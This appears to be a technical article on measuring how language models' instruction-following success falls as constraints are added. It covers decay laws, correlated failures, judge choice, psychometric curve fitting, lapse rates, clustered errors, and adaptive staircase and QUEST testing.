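Studies of instruction following often describe a collapse at some number of constraints. The product rule gives a baseline for judging such claims. Under this rule, each added constraint removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, which is 5% for a model that meets each constraint 95% of the time. That model's all-pass rate is 90% at about 2 constraints and 10% at about 45. Whatever the per-constraint pass rate, reaching 10% takes about 22 times as many constraints as reaching 90%, so the decline is spread over a wide range with no sudden drop.

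An all-pass rate near zero is weak evidence of a collapse. Eliav found that hardly any answers satisfied all 80 rules and called this a hard floor, but a model that still followed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in only 1.7% of answers.

The lower rule counts in the same experiment are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 93.8% of answers with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. Going from 10 to 20 rules multiplied its success rate by 0.80. If each further ten rules had done the same, the rate at 40 would have been 48%, twice what Eliav observed. All five models fell faster than this baseline, though one only slightly.

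So individual rules did get harder to follow, but the drop in each rule's success rate may have been small. Under the product rule, Sonnet's results correspond to a success rate per rule of 99.4% with 10 rules and 96.5% with 40. Crowding may explain part of the decline, since the essays had to fit more required words into a fixed word range.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* offers stronger evidence of a real decline because it reports the per-constraint rate, which doesn't fall just because there are more chances to fail. That rate dropped from about 96% with one instruction to between 20% and 60% with twenty. An S-shaped curve best fit the results for Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined from the start. The contradictory instructions contributed to all three curves, but they can't explain why GPT-5-mini did so much worse than Sonnet, since both received the same prompts.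 That gap nearly disappeared on programming problems, where GPT-5-mini followed 44% of the instructions when given twenty, about the same as Sonnet.

### Vasileva's decay laws

Across the 15 models in Vasileva's study, the all-pass rate fell steeply but smoothly, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. Her fitted curve is very nearly 0.687 to the power *k*, so each constraint removes about 31% of the remaining successes, starting with the first. She describes the results as a phase transition, but that term from physics refers to an abrupt change, such as water freezing.

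The average per-constraint rate fell more slowly. Vasileva modeled it as 72.0% × 0.922 to the power *k* − 1, so each added constraint reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. She fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The formula works much less well for individual models. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 79% with one constraint to 85% with three, then fell to 37% with twelve. Ten of the 15 models ended above the rates their own fitted curves predicted. The formula describes the average of a particular group of models, so a developer shouldn't use it to predict the limit of any one of them.

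The limits given earlier, such as 7 constraints for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Opus 4.7, are what Vasileva calls half-lives, meaning the first number of constraints at which a model meets all of them less than 50% of the time. As constraints were added, success rates fell from their initial level about twice as fast for constraints on structure and sentence order as for constraints on particular words or letters. Models still avoided a forbidden word nearly 90% of the time with eight or more constraints, perhaps because this doesn't require keeping count.

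She then tried three ways of raising the half-life, each on three models:

- **Planning:** Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference.
- **Self-correction:** Asking it to check and revise its answer added at most one or two constraints.
- **Retries:** Taking the best of five attempts had a similar effect. It raised the all-pass rate by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas five independent attempts should have raised it by more than 50.

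A model tends to fail the same prompt repeatedly, so a test that runs one prompt five times gives much less information than one that runs five different prompts.

### Are the failures independent?

In Vasileva's results for eight constraints, the per-constraint pass rate was 40.7% and the all-pass rate was 5.7%. That is about 75 times higher than the 0.08% given by raising 40.7% to the eighth power. These figures don't support her claim that the all-pass rate is roughly the product of the individual rates, which she infers from her conclusion that constraint failures are nearly independent.

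Much of the gap comes from averaging models of very different ability. At this count, GPT-5.5 satisfied 80.2% of constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfied 12.1%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that. The order matters because a strong model produces far more perfect answers than a model of average ability would.

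That still leaves most of the observed rate unexplained, and the half-lives show that individual models also had higher all-pass rates than the product rule predicts. GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of constraints in six-constraint prompts, so the rule predicts an all-pass rate of 40%. Since its half-life is 7, the actual rate must have been at least 50%. For Opus 4.7 with five constraints, the rule predicts 33%, but the actual rate was also at least 50%.

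This is probably because failures occur together. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067, but some pairs reached about 0.5, usually because both constraints depended on the same feature of the answer, such as its number of sentences.

A correlation of 0.067 between two constraints is weak, but it has a large effect on the chance of passing all eight. The beta-binomial model, which Harada and colleagues also tried on their data, can estimate this effect by letting the success rate vary from one answer to the next. With each AI model's own success rate and a correlation of 0.067, it gives an all-pass rate of about 2.7%.

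| Assumption, with eight constraints | All-pass rate |
|---|---|
| One average model, independent failures | 0.08% |
| 15 separate models, independent failures | 1.5% |
| 15 separate models, correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Answers that fail as a whole probably explain much of the remainder. A refusal or a cut-off answer can violate nearly every constraint at once. If a fifth of answers fail completely, the other four fifths must do better than average to produce a given per-constraint pass rate, and with eight constraints the all-pass rate is nearly five times what the product rule predicts. Among the models Vasileva tested, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused in about half of their failures on satisfiable prompts. Her correlation figure understates this effect because it uses the median across models for each pair of constraints, and a few models with many refusals barely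 change the median.

Vasileva also compares the all-pass rate with a product-rule baseline at each constraint count, and reports that models beat it by 26 points with one constraint but by only 1 point with twelve. She takes this as a sign that failures become independent when there are many constraints. But with one constraint, the product is just that constraint's pass rate, so an accurate baseline would match the all-pass rate. The baseline appears to use success rates averaged over all counts, which are too low when there are few constraints.

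A developer can raise a low threshold by preventing whole-answer failures as well as by improving compliance with individual constraints, although Vasileva argues that only the second will work. In her own results, Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when she gave it four times as much room for its output. A tester should therefore count refusals and unfinished answers separately, particularly at low loads, where they also affect the lapse rate.

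### Programs and judges

The pass criterion also depends on who or what checks the answer. Harada and colleagues compared a checking program with GPT-4o acting as a judge. With five instructions, the program passed 57.4% of answers and the judge passed 81.5%. With ten, the program passed 21.3% and the judge passed 65.7%. GPT-4o's 50% threshold is therefore between five and six instructions when the program checks the answers, but above ten when the judge does.

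The product rule helps explain why the gap grows. With ten instructions, the program's result corresponds to a failure rate of about 14% per instruction and the judge's to about 4%. If the judge rarely rejected good answers, it must have missed around 70% of the violations. The judge wrongly passes an answer only when it misses every violation in it, but this happens often when most bad answers contain only one or two.

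Newer judge models also give different pass rates for the same answers. Xu and colleagues had three models grade the same answers to 1,471 tasks with requirements such as keeping to a persona. The average all-pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. All three judges ranked the tested models almost identically, so any of them would work for a leaderboard, but a threshold depends on the actual rate. In these tasks the all-pass rate fell by about three points per added requirement, so a seven-point difference between judges would move a threshold by about two requirements.

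Programs score the same answer the same way every time, but the score can be wrong. An audit of an early version of Vasileva's test found problems with 10.2% of the recorded failures. Most often, a model followed a constraint in its text but broke it in an added note, for example by naming the letter it had avoided. To fix this, Vasileva had models put their answer between two markers and scored only the text between them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers in only 47% of its answers, so the program often scored its reasoning as well.

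Scoring programs can also be too lenient. When Vasileva required blocks of computer code, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty blocks, because the program counted the blocks without checking for code inside them.

A program is still the better choice for constraints it can check, as long as someone reads a sample of both passes and failures. Tone, relevance and similar qualities require a person or a model as judge. The tester should use the same judge at every load and compare it with human graders near the threshold, where errors matter most. Every answer and the verdict on each constraint are also worth saving. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* found a bug in its check for short titles after the experiment ended, and could correct the scores from its saved answers without rerunning any model.

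## Fitting the curve and reading off the threshold

A constant-stimuli test produces a short table of the loads, the number of answers at each load and the number that passed. The threshold usually lies between two of those loads. A straight line between the neighbouring points gives a rough value, but it ignores the other points and doesn't show how far chance could have moved the result. A fitted curve uses every answer, and standard statistical methods can estimate its uncertainty.

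### The general equation

Psychologists usually build the psychometric function from an S-shaped curve, *F*, squeezed between a floor and a ceiling:

success(*k*) = guess rate + (1 − guess rate − lapse rate) × *F*(*k*)

Here *k* is the load, and *F* describes the ability the tester wants to measure. For constraints, *F* falls from 1 at very low loads towards 0 at very high ones. It has two parameters, one for its position and one for its steepness, so the whole curve has four (Treutwein and Strasburger, *Fitting the psychometric function*, 1999).

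The guess rate is the floor of the curve. In a multiple-choice test with four options, it is about 25%. For a single constraint, it is the chance that an answer would satisfy the constraint even if the model ignored it. Many short answers contain no semicolons, for example, so a ban on semicolons has a high guess rate. When an answer must satisfy every item on a long list, the guess rate is close to zero, because an answer is unlikely to satisfy them all by chance. A checker that passes bad answers also raises the floor.

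The lapse rate is the gap between the ceiling and 100%. A language model can lapse by refusing a harmless request or returning a truncated answer, and a checker that rejects good answers has the same effect. These failures count as lapses only if they would occur at any load. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study of choices based on flashes and beeps, likewise notes that errors on the easiest stimuli tested aren't automatically lapses, because those stimuli may still be hard.

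That caution also applies to constraint tests. Some of Vasileva's constraints, such as stating the answer's own word count, are hard to follow even on their own, so not every failure with one constraint is a lapse. Refusals that become more common as the list grows aren't lapses either. They are part of the fall in *F*, unless the tester counts them separately.

### Logistic or Weibull, linear or logarithmic

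Several formulas can serve as *F*. Three common ones, written so that they fall with load, are:

| Form | *F*(*k*) | Value at zero load |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, linear load | 1 / (1 + exp((*k* − *m*)/*s*)) | below 1 |
| Logistic, logarithmic load | 1 / (1 + (*k*/*m*)^*b*) | exactly 1 |
| Weibull | exp(−(*k*/*a*)^*b*) | exactly 1 |

In both logistic forms, *m* is the load at which *F* is one half. In the Weibull, *a* is the load at which *F* has fallen to 37%. A larger *b* or a smaller *s* makes the curve steeper.

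The choice of axis matters most at the ends of the curve. A logarithmic logistic with *m* = 10 and *b* = 2 has the same midpoint, and the same steepness there, as a linear one with *m* = 10 and *s* = 5. At zero constraints the linear curve is only at 88%, so it predicts failures on prompts that have no constraints, and these can be hard to separate from lapses in the fit. At 40 constraints the logarithmic curve is still at 6%, while the linear one has dropped to 0.2%. A logarithmic axis suits loads that the tester multiplies, such as text lengths that double at each step. It is also a sensible default for constraint counts, which can't go below zero.

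The Weibull is particularly useful for all-pass rates because *b* measures how much harder individual constraints get to follow as the list grows. With *b* = 1, the curve is exactly the product rule. A fitted *b* above 1 means that success falls faster than the rule predicts.

Two different curves closely fit Eliav's all-pass rates for Claude Sonnet 5 with 10, 20 and 40 rules. A Weibull with *a* = 34.3 and *b* = 2.25 comes within one percentage point of all three rates, and a logarithmic logistic with *m* = 28 and *b* = 3 comes within two. Their 50% thresholds, 29 and 28 rules, are close enough for most purposes, but their 10% thresholds differ more, at 50 and 58 rules. At 80 rules, the Weibull predicts 0.1% success and the logistic predicts 4%.

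Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II* (2001), found a similar pattern when they fitted four forms, including the logistic and the Weibull, to the same simulated data. The choice of form had almost no effect on the uncertainty of the threshold at the midpoint of *F*, but at the 20% point it could nearly double the width of the interval. A tester who needs a threshold far from the middle should therefore fit more than one form and report the spread. The report should also give the formula, because the names are confusing. *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions*, a guide from the curve-fitting package Palamedes Toolbox, distinguishes four related functions that researchers often mix up.

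### Finding the best curve

The usual way to set the parameters is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable. If *n* answers at some load include *y* passes, and the curve predicts a success rate of *p* there, that load contributes

*y* × log(*p*) + (*n* − *y*) × log(1 − *p*)

to the total. A program adjusts the parameters until the sum over all loads is as large as possible.

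Suppose 45 of 100 answers pass with ten constraints. A curve that predicts 47.5% has a natural log-likelihood of −68.9 at that load, and one that predicts 30% has −73.8. The difference of 4.9 means the first curve makes this result about 130 times more probable. The second curve could fit better overall only if it fit the other loads much better.

### From curve to threshold

To find the threshold, the tester solves the equation backwards. For a target success rate *p*, the first step is to find the value that *F* must have:

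*F* = (*p* − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate − lapse rate)

The second step is to find the load at which *F* has that value. For the logarithmic logistic, this is

*k* = *m* × ((1 − *F*)/*F*)^(1/*b*)

Suppose a model has a guess rate of 0, a lapse rate of 0.05 and *F* = 1/(1 + (*k*/10)²), where *k* is the number of constraints. For 50% success, *F* must be 0.5/0.95 = 0.526, which gives a threshold of about 9.5 constraints. For 80%, *F* must be 0.842, and the threshold is about 4.3. There is no usable 95% threshold, because the model fails 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the constraints, so *F* would have to be exactly 1, which happens only with zero constraints.

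The midpoint of *F* in this example is 10 constraints, where the model succeeds 47.5% of the time. Wichmann and Hill, like many psychologists, use "threshold" for the midpoint of *F*, but a developer usually wants the load that gives a stated success rate. The two values are close here, but a guess rate can make them very different. If the same model were answering four-option questions, with a guess rate of 0.25, its 50% threshold would be 13.4 constraints instead of 9.5, even with the same *F*.

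### Why the lapse rate should not be fixed at zero

Leaving out the lapse rate can greatly distort the fitted slope, even though the rate is usually small and of little interest in itself. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) gives the example of a visual test with two response options and six blocks of 50 trials. With one trial to go, the observer has made no errors in the easiest block, and the fitted slope is 1.045. On the last trial the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, that one error cuts the slope to 0.560. If the lapse rate is estimated as part of the fit, it comes out at 1.4% and the slope barely changes, at 1.062.

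This happens because log(1 − *p*) is a huge negative number when the curve predicts a success rate *p* very close to 100%, so a single failure sharply lowers the log-likelihood. A curve without lapses can reduce this penalty only by becoming shallower, even if it then fits worse elsewhere. For language models, the risk is at low loads, where one refusal can have the same effect as the blink.

More data does not help. Suppose a tester runs the model in the worked example with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 constraints, collects so many answers that chance hardly matters, and fits a logarithmic logistic with no lapse rate. The fitted *b* is 1.6 instead of 2, and the thresholds come out too low:

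| Success rate | True threshold | Lapse rate fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 95% | none | 1.4 |

The last row is the most misleading, because the fit promises 95% success at a load where the model never achieves it.

Wichmann and Hill checked how general the problem is by simulating 672,000 experiments, with lapse rates from 0 to 5% and seven ways of placing the test levels. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made slopes up to 30% too shallow. Adding trials left the bias about the same but narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so larger experiments were more likely to produce false conclusions. Fixing the lapse rate at a small value such as 2% helped only when the true rate was within about one percentage point of that value. They recommend estimating the lapse rate as part of the fit, constrained to between 0 and 6%, and report that this makes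 the estimates essentially unbiased with 480 trials or more.

Nicolaas Prins of the University of Mississippi disputes that last claim. In *The psychometric function: The lapse rate revisited* (2012), he confirmed that fixing the lapse rate at zero causes bias, but found that the threshold and slope estimates were still significantly biased when he let the rate vary, as Wichmann and Hill advise. According to the Palamedes Toolbox website, the problem occurs when few or no trials lie where the curve is nearly flat, because the data then contain almost no information about the lapse rate.

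Both sides agree that the fit needs a lapse rate and that the data need some very easy prompts to estimate it from. The upper limit of 6% is harder to carry over to AI models. Wichmann and Hill chose it for trained human observers, and suggest that anyone who lapses more often may need replacing. A model that refuses 15% of harmless requests is a legitimate subject, and a 6% limit would make its fitted curve too shallow. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, found the same problem in human data. In 45 of 489 experiments, the lapse rate was well above the older software's 5% limit, and the software fitted curves that were too shallow. Their program has no hard limit but treats high lapse rates as less likely.

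A language model's refusals and truncated answers are visible in the transcript, so a tester can count these failures at low loads and check whether the fitted lapse rate is plausible. Psychologists don't have this advantage because they can't see a lapse of attention.

### How uncertain is the threshold?

One way to get an interval is the delta method, which converts uncertainty about the success rate into uncertainty about the load. At the 50% threshold in the worked example, each added constraint lowers the success rate by five percentage points. If the fitted success rate there has a standard error of five points, the threshold has a standard error of about one constraint, and its 95% interval runs from about 7.5 to 11.4. Doing the same calculation on the logarithm of the load keeps the interval above zero.

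The delta method assumes that the curve is nearly straight across the interval and that there are plenty of data. Wichmann and Hill warn that methods of this kind can be badly wrong for typical psychophysical experiments, which have 4 to 10 levels and 20 to 100 trials at each. They prefer the bootstrap, which replaces the formula with simulation:

1. Fit the curve to the real results.
2. Use the fitted success rates to simulate a new set of results, with the same loads and the same number of answers at each.
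3. Fit the curve again and record the threshold.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the thresholds.

This works only if the first fit is close to the true curve. Wichmann and Hill therefore suggest repeating the simulation from eight other plausible curves near the fitted one and reporting the widest interval. Of the seven sets of levels they compared, the two worst had no level at which observers were right at least 95% of the time. Moving one level from 75% to 95% correct improved every estimate, including those of thresholds well below 95%. For a language model, this means including at least one very low load, even when estimating the 50% point.

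A bootstrap captures only the variation it simulates. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) fitted logistic curves to the stage of recognition that language models reached over a series of exchanges, as judged by four raters. Its intervals come from resampling the raters, so they show how much the result depends on who did the rating, but not how much it would change with a new set of conversations.

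Even so, some of these intervals are very wide. Claude Haiku 4.5's was narrow, running from 2.4 to 2.7 around a midpoint of 2.5. Claude Opus 3's curve was nearly flat and explained only 7% of the variation in its data, but the program still returned a midpoint of 24.9, with an interval of 2.8 to 27.8. GPT-5.1 Thinking's curve explained 93% of the variation, but the interval for its midpoint ran from 2.4 to 22.9. A fitting program will nearly always return a threshold, and that threshold can be imprecise even when the curve fits closely.

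### Does the curve fit?

The standard measure of misfit is the deviance, which is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the fitted curve and that of a perfect fit matching the observed rate at every load. If a curve predicts a 60% pass rate at some load and 45 of 100 answers pass, that load adds 9.1 to the deviance. Chance alone adds about 1 per load on average, so either the curve is wrong there or the answers vary more than independent trials should.

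Many programs compare the total deviance with the chi-squared distribution, which Wichmann and Hill found unreliable. A more accurate check is to simulate about 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve and see whether the real data's deviance is unusually large compared with theirs. In one simulated experiment with six levels and 50 trials at each, the chi-squared comparison missed 60% of the poor fits that the more accurate check caught. With only two trials per level, it could instead reject 90% of the good fits.

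A curve can have an acceptable overall deviance and still miss the data systematically. In one of Wichmann's own experiments, the deviance was at the 48th percentile of the simulations, but the curve was too low where it predicted poor performance and too high where it predicted good performance. This trend was too strong to be chance. A quick plot of the curve's errors against load can reveal the same problem. Plotting them in the order of testing can reveal that a hosted model changed partway through.

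Every form of *F* in the table above can only go down, so no choice of parameters will help if success doesn't fall steadily. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, did better with three of Vasileva's constraints than with one.

### What counts as an independent trial

The likelihood formula, the bootstrap and the deviance all treat the answers as independent. That is reasonable if each answer comes from a different prompt, chosen at random from the kind the tester cares about. The prompts can vary widely in difficulty, because the success rate is an average over them.

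Running the same prompt 100 times at temperature zero gives about as much information as running it once. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it gives the same answer, or nearly the same, every time. A tester who repeats one ten-constraint prompt at this setting will probably see 0% or 100% success, even if half of all ten-constraint prompts would pass.

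Answers vary at higher temperatures, but less than one might expect. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs, pass or fail, on 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, where 1 means they always agree.

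The effect on precision follows from a formula that survey researchers developed for people sampled in neighbourhoods. If answers come in groups of *m*, and answers in the same group have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

This factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative, and the standard error grows by its square root. The table applies the formula to 100 answers at the 50% threshold of the worked example, using Zhou and colleagues' correlation in the two middle rows:

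| 100 answers from | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error of success rate | 95% interval for threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, run once | 1 | 100 | 5 points | 7.5 to 11.4 |
| 20 prompts, run 5 times | 4.0 | 25 | 10 points | 5.6 to 13.4 |
| 10 prompts, run 10 times | 7.7 | 13 | 14 points | 4.0 to 14.9 |
| 1 prompt at temperature zero | 100 | 1 | 50 points | useless |

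A tester who ignored the grouping would report the interval in the first row in every case. Fitting the curve to several loads would give a smaller standard error at the threshold, but grouping would inflate it in the same way.

Weak correlations also matter when the groups are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention particular people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was only 0.26, but the design effect was 5.9, so the answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

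A budget is therefore usually better spent on new prompts than on repeats. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for their median model by only 14%. Repeats may help more in a threshold test, because the model is likely to pass many of the prompts near the threshold on some runs and fail them on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For these, unlimited repetition would remove two thirds of the variance, which narrows the interval by 42%. Repeats also make sense when new prompts are expensive to write and check.

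Lowering the temperature to get steadier results doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's similar example with true-or-false questions, going from a temperature of 1 to 0 removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions. With one run per question, the total variation stays the same, and the tester can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated runs. The test should use the temperature that people will actually use.

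Verdicts on constraints within one answer are also correlated, which matters when the tester fits the per-constraint rate. A hundred answers with 40 constraints each give 4,000 verdicts, but even with Vasileva's weak average correlation of 0.067, the design effect is 3.6. With four constraints per answer, it is only 1.2. An ordinary fit treats a 40-constraint answer as ten times as informative as a four-constraint one, when the true ratio is about three, so the fit gives high loads too much weight. The all-pass rate avoids this problem because each answer gives one verdict.

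The same goes for asking a judge model to grade an answer several times, because a judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether each solution was correct. On the balanced half of their test, ten verdicts gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

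### Three remedies

The simplest correction is a clustered standard error. It adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of answers in the same group. The term is large when the two answers tend to succeed or fail together and close to zero when they don't. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real tests of Anthropic's models. The clustered error was three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered errors from ordinary test results.

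The equivalent for a fitted threshold is to bootstrap whole groups. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement from the real set, keeps all the answers to each one and refits the curve, rather than simulating independent answers. If the same writing task appears at every load, as in Harada and colleagues' benchmark, the task is the group and all its versions stay together. This method needs a reasonable number of groups, because a sample of, say, five tasks is too small to show how much results vary between tasks.

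A mixed model instead describes the grouping directly. It gives each prompt its own difficulty, which shifts that prompt's curve left or right, and estimates how widely these difficulties vary. *Who Gets Named* used such a model. Mixed models need more than one answer to most prompts or tasks, since a single pass or fail can't distinguish a hard prompt from bad luck.

The threshold from a mixed model describes a typical prompt. The success rate averaged over all prompts falls more gradually as constraints are added, because hard prompts fail at lower loads and easy ones at higher loads. Suppose the typical prompt follows the worked example's *F* with no lapses, so that its 80% threshold is 5.0 constraints. If difficulty varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 on the logistic scale, 80% of all answers succeed at a load of only about 3.4. The 50% threshold is the same in both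 cases. A developer who will send many different prompts needs the averaged threshold, and can calculate it from the fitted model.

The third remedy is to fit the beta-binomial model from the previous section, which lets the success rate vary between groups and has one extra parameter, *η*, for the size of that variation. This surplus variation, called overdispersion, is common even among trained human observers. Schütt and colleagues write the design effect as 1 + (*N* − 1) × *η*², where *N* is the number of trials in a group. With *η* = 0.2, which they consider moderate, a group of 100 trials has a design effect of about 5. In their simulations at that level, the model's 95% intervals contained the true value 92% to 97% of the time. Ordinary fits did worse, and their intervals became less reliable as trials were added.

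The tester still has to define the groups for the beta-binomial fit. When Schütt and colleagues split each true group in two before fitting, the intervals were too narrow for strongly overdispersed data. Merging groups did no harm as long as performance wasn't drifting. For language models, all runs of one prompt should therefore go into the same group.

None of these corrections covers choices that stayed the same throughout the test, such as the temperature and the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes the effects of these choices from variation that shrinks as the tester averages over more test items, prompt wordings and repeated runs. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the effects of the fixed choices, so a tester who suspects that one of them matters has to measure the threshold again under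 a different setting and report both results.

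## Choosing the next test level with staircases and Bayesian methods

A tester who fixes every load in advance has to guess roughly where the threshold lies. Published tests of instruction following, such as Vasileva's grid of 1 to 12 constraints, generally fix the counts in advance. An adaptive test instead uses earlier results to choose each new load. The adaptive procedures below come from research on the senses and need some changes to work with language models.

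### The simple staircase

For constraint counts, a simple staircase works like this:

1. Choose a starting load that the model can probably handle, such as 4 constraints, and a large step, such as 8.
2. Give the model a new prompt with that many constraints and score the answer as a pass or a failure.
3. After a pass, add one step to the load. After a failure, subtract one step.
4. Each time the direction changes, record the load at which it changed. This is a reversal. Halve the step at each of the first two reversals, then keep it constant.
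5. Stop after a set number of trials, and average the loads at the later reversals.

The table shows an invented run for the model from the previous section's worked example, which has a 5% lapse rate and a 50% threshold of 9.5 constraints.

| Trial | Constraints | Result | Reversal | Change in load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | pass | | +8 |
| 2 | 12 | fail | yes | −4 |
| 3 | 8 | pass | yes | +2 |
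| 4 | 10 | pass | | +2 |
| 5 | 12 | fail | yes | −2 |
| 6 | 10 | fail | | −2 |
| 7 | 8 | pass | yes | +2 |
| 8 | 10 | pass | | +2 |
| 9 | 12 | fail | yes | −2 |
| 10 | 10 | fail | | −2 |
| 11 | 8 | fail | | −2 |
| 12 | 6 | pass | yes | +2 |
| 13 | 8 | pass | | +2 |
| 14 | 10 | fail | yes | −2 |
| 15 | 8 | pass | yes | +2 |

The tester ignores the first two reversals because they happened while the steps were still large. The other six, at 12, 8, 12, 6, 10 and 8 constraints, average 9.3. An even number of reversals is best because it includes as many peaks as troughs.

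The steps up and down are equal, so the load tends to rise where the model passes more than half the time and fall where it fails more than half the time. This keeps the run near the 50% point.

The estimate is this close to 9.5 partly by luck. Even if all 15 trials had been exactly at the threshold, the standard error would have been about 2.6 constraints. Reducing it to one constraint takes about 100 trials. Averaging the reversals also ignores many of the results, and simulations have shown that the average can be biased under realistic conditions. Fitting a curve to all the trials is usually better.

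### Aiming above 50%

Most developers want to know how many constraints a model can handle reliably, so they need a target pass rate above 50%. Levitt's transformed staircases raise the target by having the tester add constraints only after several passes in a row at the same load, but remove some after any failure.

Suppose the rule requires two passes in a row. If the model passes with probability *p* at some load, the next move from that load is upward with probability *p* × *p*. The staircase balances where upward and downward moves are equally likely:

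*p*² = 0.5, so *p* = 0.707

For a rule that requires *n* passes in a row, the target is 0.5 to the power 1/*n*. The table gives the loads at which the model in the worked example reaches each target.

| Passes needed to add constraints | Target success rate | Load in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.5 constraints |
| 2 | 70.7% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 79.4% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 3.6 |

The rule for two passes is the most familiar, and Tan and Pizlo present it alongside the rule for four in lecture notes at Purdue University. A tester who wants a target below 50% can reverse the rule, adding constraints after any pass and removing them only after two failures in a row, which gives a target of 29.3%.

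High targets require many trials. Requiring thirteen passes in a row before raising the load gives a target of 94.8%, and requiring fourteen gives 95.2%, so a 95% threshold needs one or the other. Near that target, the load changes only about ten times in 100 trials on average.

The weighted staircase, which Christian Kaernbach proposed in 1991, changes the load after every trial but uses unequal steps. Let the load rise by *U* after a pass and fall by *D* after a failure. At the target success rate *p*, the expected change is zero:

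*p* × *U* = (1 − *p*) × *D*, so *D*/*U* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

For a 75% target, the drop in load after a failure must be three times the rise after a pass, and for a 95% target it must be 19 times the rise. At 95%, if each pass adds one constraint, each failure has to remove 19, which is impossible for a model that can handle only ten. The rule is more practical for loads in the hundreds, such as required keywords, especially when steps are proportional to the load. A pass could raise the number of keywords by 2%, and a failure would then divide it by 1.02^19, or about 1.46, which is a 31% cut.

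The two steps are easy to swap. Kaernbach later pointed out in a mailing-list reply that the formula in the 1991 paper has them reversed. The direction also differs between fields, since a success makes the tone quieter in a hearing test but adds constraints here.

*Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted staircase with professional truck testers. The testers felt two launches and said whether the second had accelerated more or less than the first. A wrong answer increased the difference by two steps and a right answer reduced it by one, to target the difference that testers would judge correctly two thirds of the time. After 20 trials per simulator setting, the researchers fitted a curve to the answers instead of averaging the reversals.

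They also describe a mistake in an earlier study of acceleration in a real car, which used the simple staircase for a similar two-choice question. That staircase targets 50% correct, which a driver can reach by guessing, so the study's thresholds may be smaller than the differences drivers can reliably feel. Someone testing a language model could easily make the same mistake by using the simple staircase with true-or-false questions.

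One driver in the simulator was usually right even at the smallest difference available, 4%, so the staircase could not go any lower. A constraint test has a similar limit at one constraint. The model in the worked example has no 95% threshold, so a staircase aiming for 95% would drop to one constraint and mostly stay there. The tester should then report that there is no 95% threshold within the range, rather than report the average of the reversals.

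### QUEST

A staircase chooses each load from the last few results. Bayesian methods use all the results so far. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, is a well-known example, and its name stands for "quick estimation by sequential testing". Its steps are:

1. Prior: list the possible thresholds and give each a probability. A tester with no idea where the threshold lies can make them all equally likely.
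2. Load: give the next prompt at the most probable threshold.
3. Update: multiply each threshold's probability by the chance of the observed result if that threshold were the true one. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Stop: finish after a fixed number of trials, or when most of the probability lies within a narrow enough range.

This example of one update has only three possible thresholds (5, 10 and 20 constraints), all equally likely at first. It uses the logarithmic logistic curve from the previous section, with *b* = 2. The lapse rate is zero to keep the arithmetic short, though a real test should allow for lapses. The model gets a prompt with 10 constraints and passes.

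| Possible threshold | Before | Chance of passing with 10 constraints | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3% | 20% | 0.067 | 13.3% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 50% | 0.167 | 33.3% |
| 20 | 33.3% | 80% | 0.267 | 53.3% |

One pass has made a threshold of 20 constraints four times as likely as a threshold of 5. QUEST would test 20 constraints next because that is the most probable threshold. ZEST, a variant, would test the average of the possible thresholds, weighted by their probabilities. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, that average is about 13 constraints.

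QUEST treats the slope, guess rate and lapse rate as known. This is a large assumption for a new language model, whose slope nobody has measured.

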